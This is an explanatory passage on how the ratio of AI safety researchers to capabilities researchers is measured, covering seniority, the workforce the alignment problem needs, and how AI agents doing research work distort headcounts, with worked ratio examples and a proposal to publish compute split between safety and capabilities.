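A headcount ignores seniority, so a first-year doctoral student counts the same as the head of a laboratory. Aschenbrenner remarked that the seven people on OpenAI's team were not among its "most legendary" researchers, which matters if a few people are responsible for most of the progress. Tencent Research Institute thought that fewer than 1,000 of the 300,000 people in its count could lead the development of AI. The usual ratios understate the gap if leading researchers are rarer in safety than in capabilities, and overstate it if they are more common.

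A ratio also doesn't show how many people the problem needs. One reader of McAleese's 2025 analysis compared the field's 1,100 FTE with the 690,900 in green jobs in the United Kingdom in 2023. McAleese replied that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took one, Isaac Newton. He thought a few thousand talented people could make progress on a major technical problem. The reader accepted that this was possible but thought having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

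AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, now do some of the companies' technical work. According to Shortform, Harris said that AI already does as much as 90% of the programming at companies like Anthropic. The frontier companies also plan to have AI systems solve the alignment problem for future models, according to the policy note.

None of these agents would appear in a staff list, a LinkedIn search or a survey, so a count of people misses their work. A count of papers would credit that work to the people named on them. As agents let each person publish more, estimating the number of people from the number of papers will produce totals that are too high.

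It is unclear how much alignment research can be handed over to AI agents. According to the policy note, the companies' methods for doing this have had very limited success so far and may be too immature to judge. Alignment researchers also have to work out what to measure, especially for systems whose answers people can't check.

Agents can do capabilities research too, so their effect on the ratio depends on how a company divides them. The company with 280 capabilities researchers and 10 safety researchers has a ratio of 28 to 1. If its agents do the work of five extra people for every capabilities researcher and two for every safety researcher, the ratio of research labour is 1,680 to 30, or 56 to 1, twice the ratio of people. If those two figures are swapped, it is 840 to 60, or 14 to 1.

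Those conversions are much easier to invent than to measure. A company can start 1,000 copies of an agent and stop them an hour later, so counting copies would be meaningless. Estimating how long people would have taken to do the same work is better, but someone has to judge every task and decide how to treat failed attempts. The simplest figure to collect is probably the computing power that agents use for safety research and for capabilities research. Companies could publish it alongside their staff numbers without converting one into the other.
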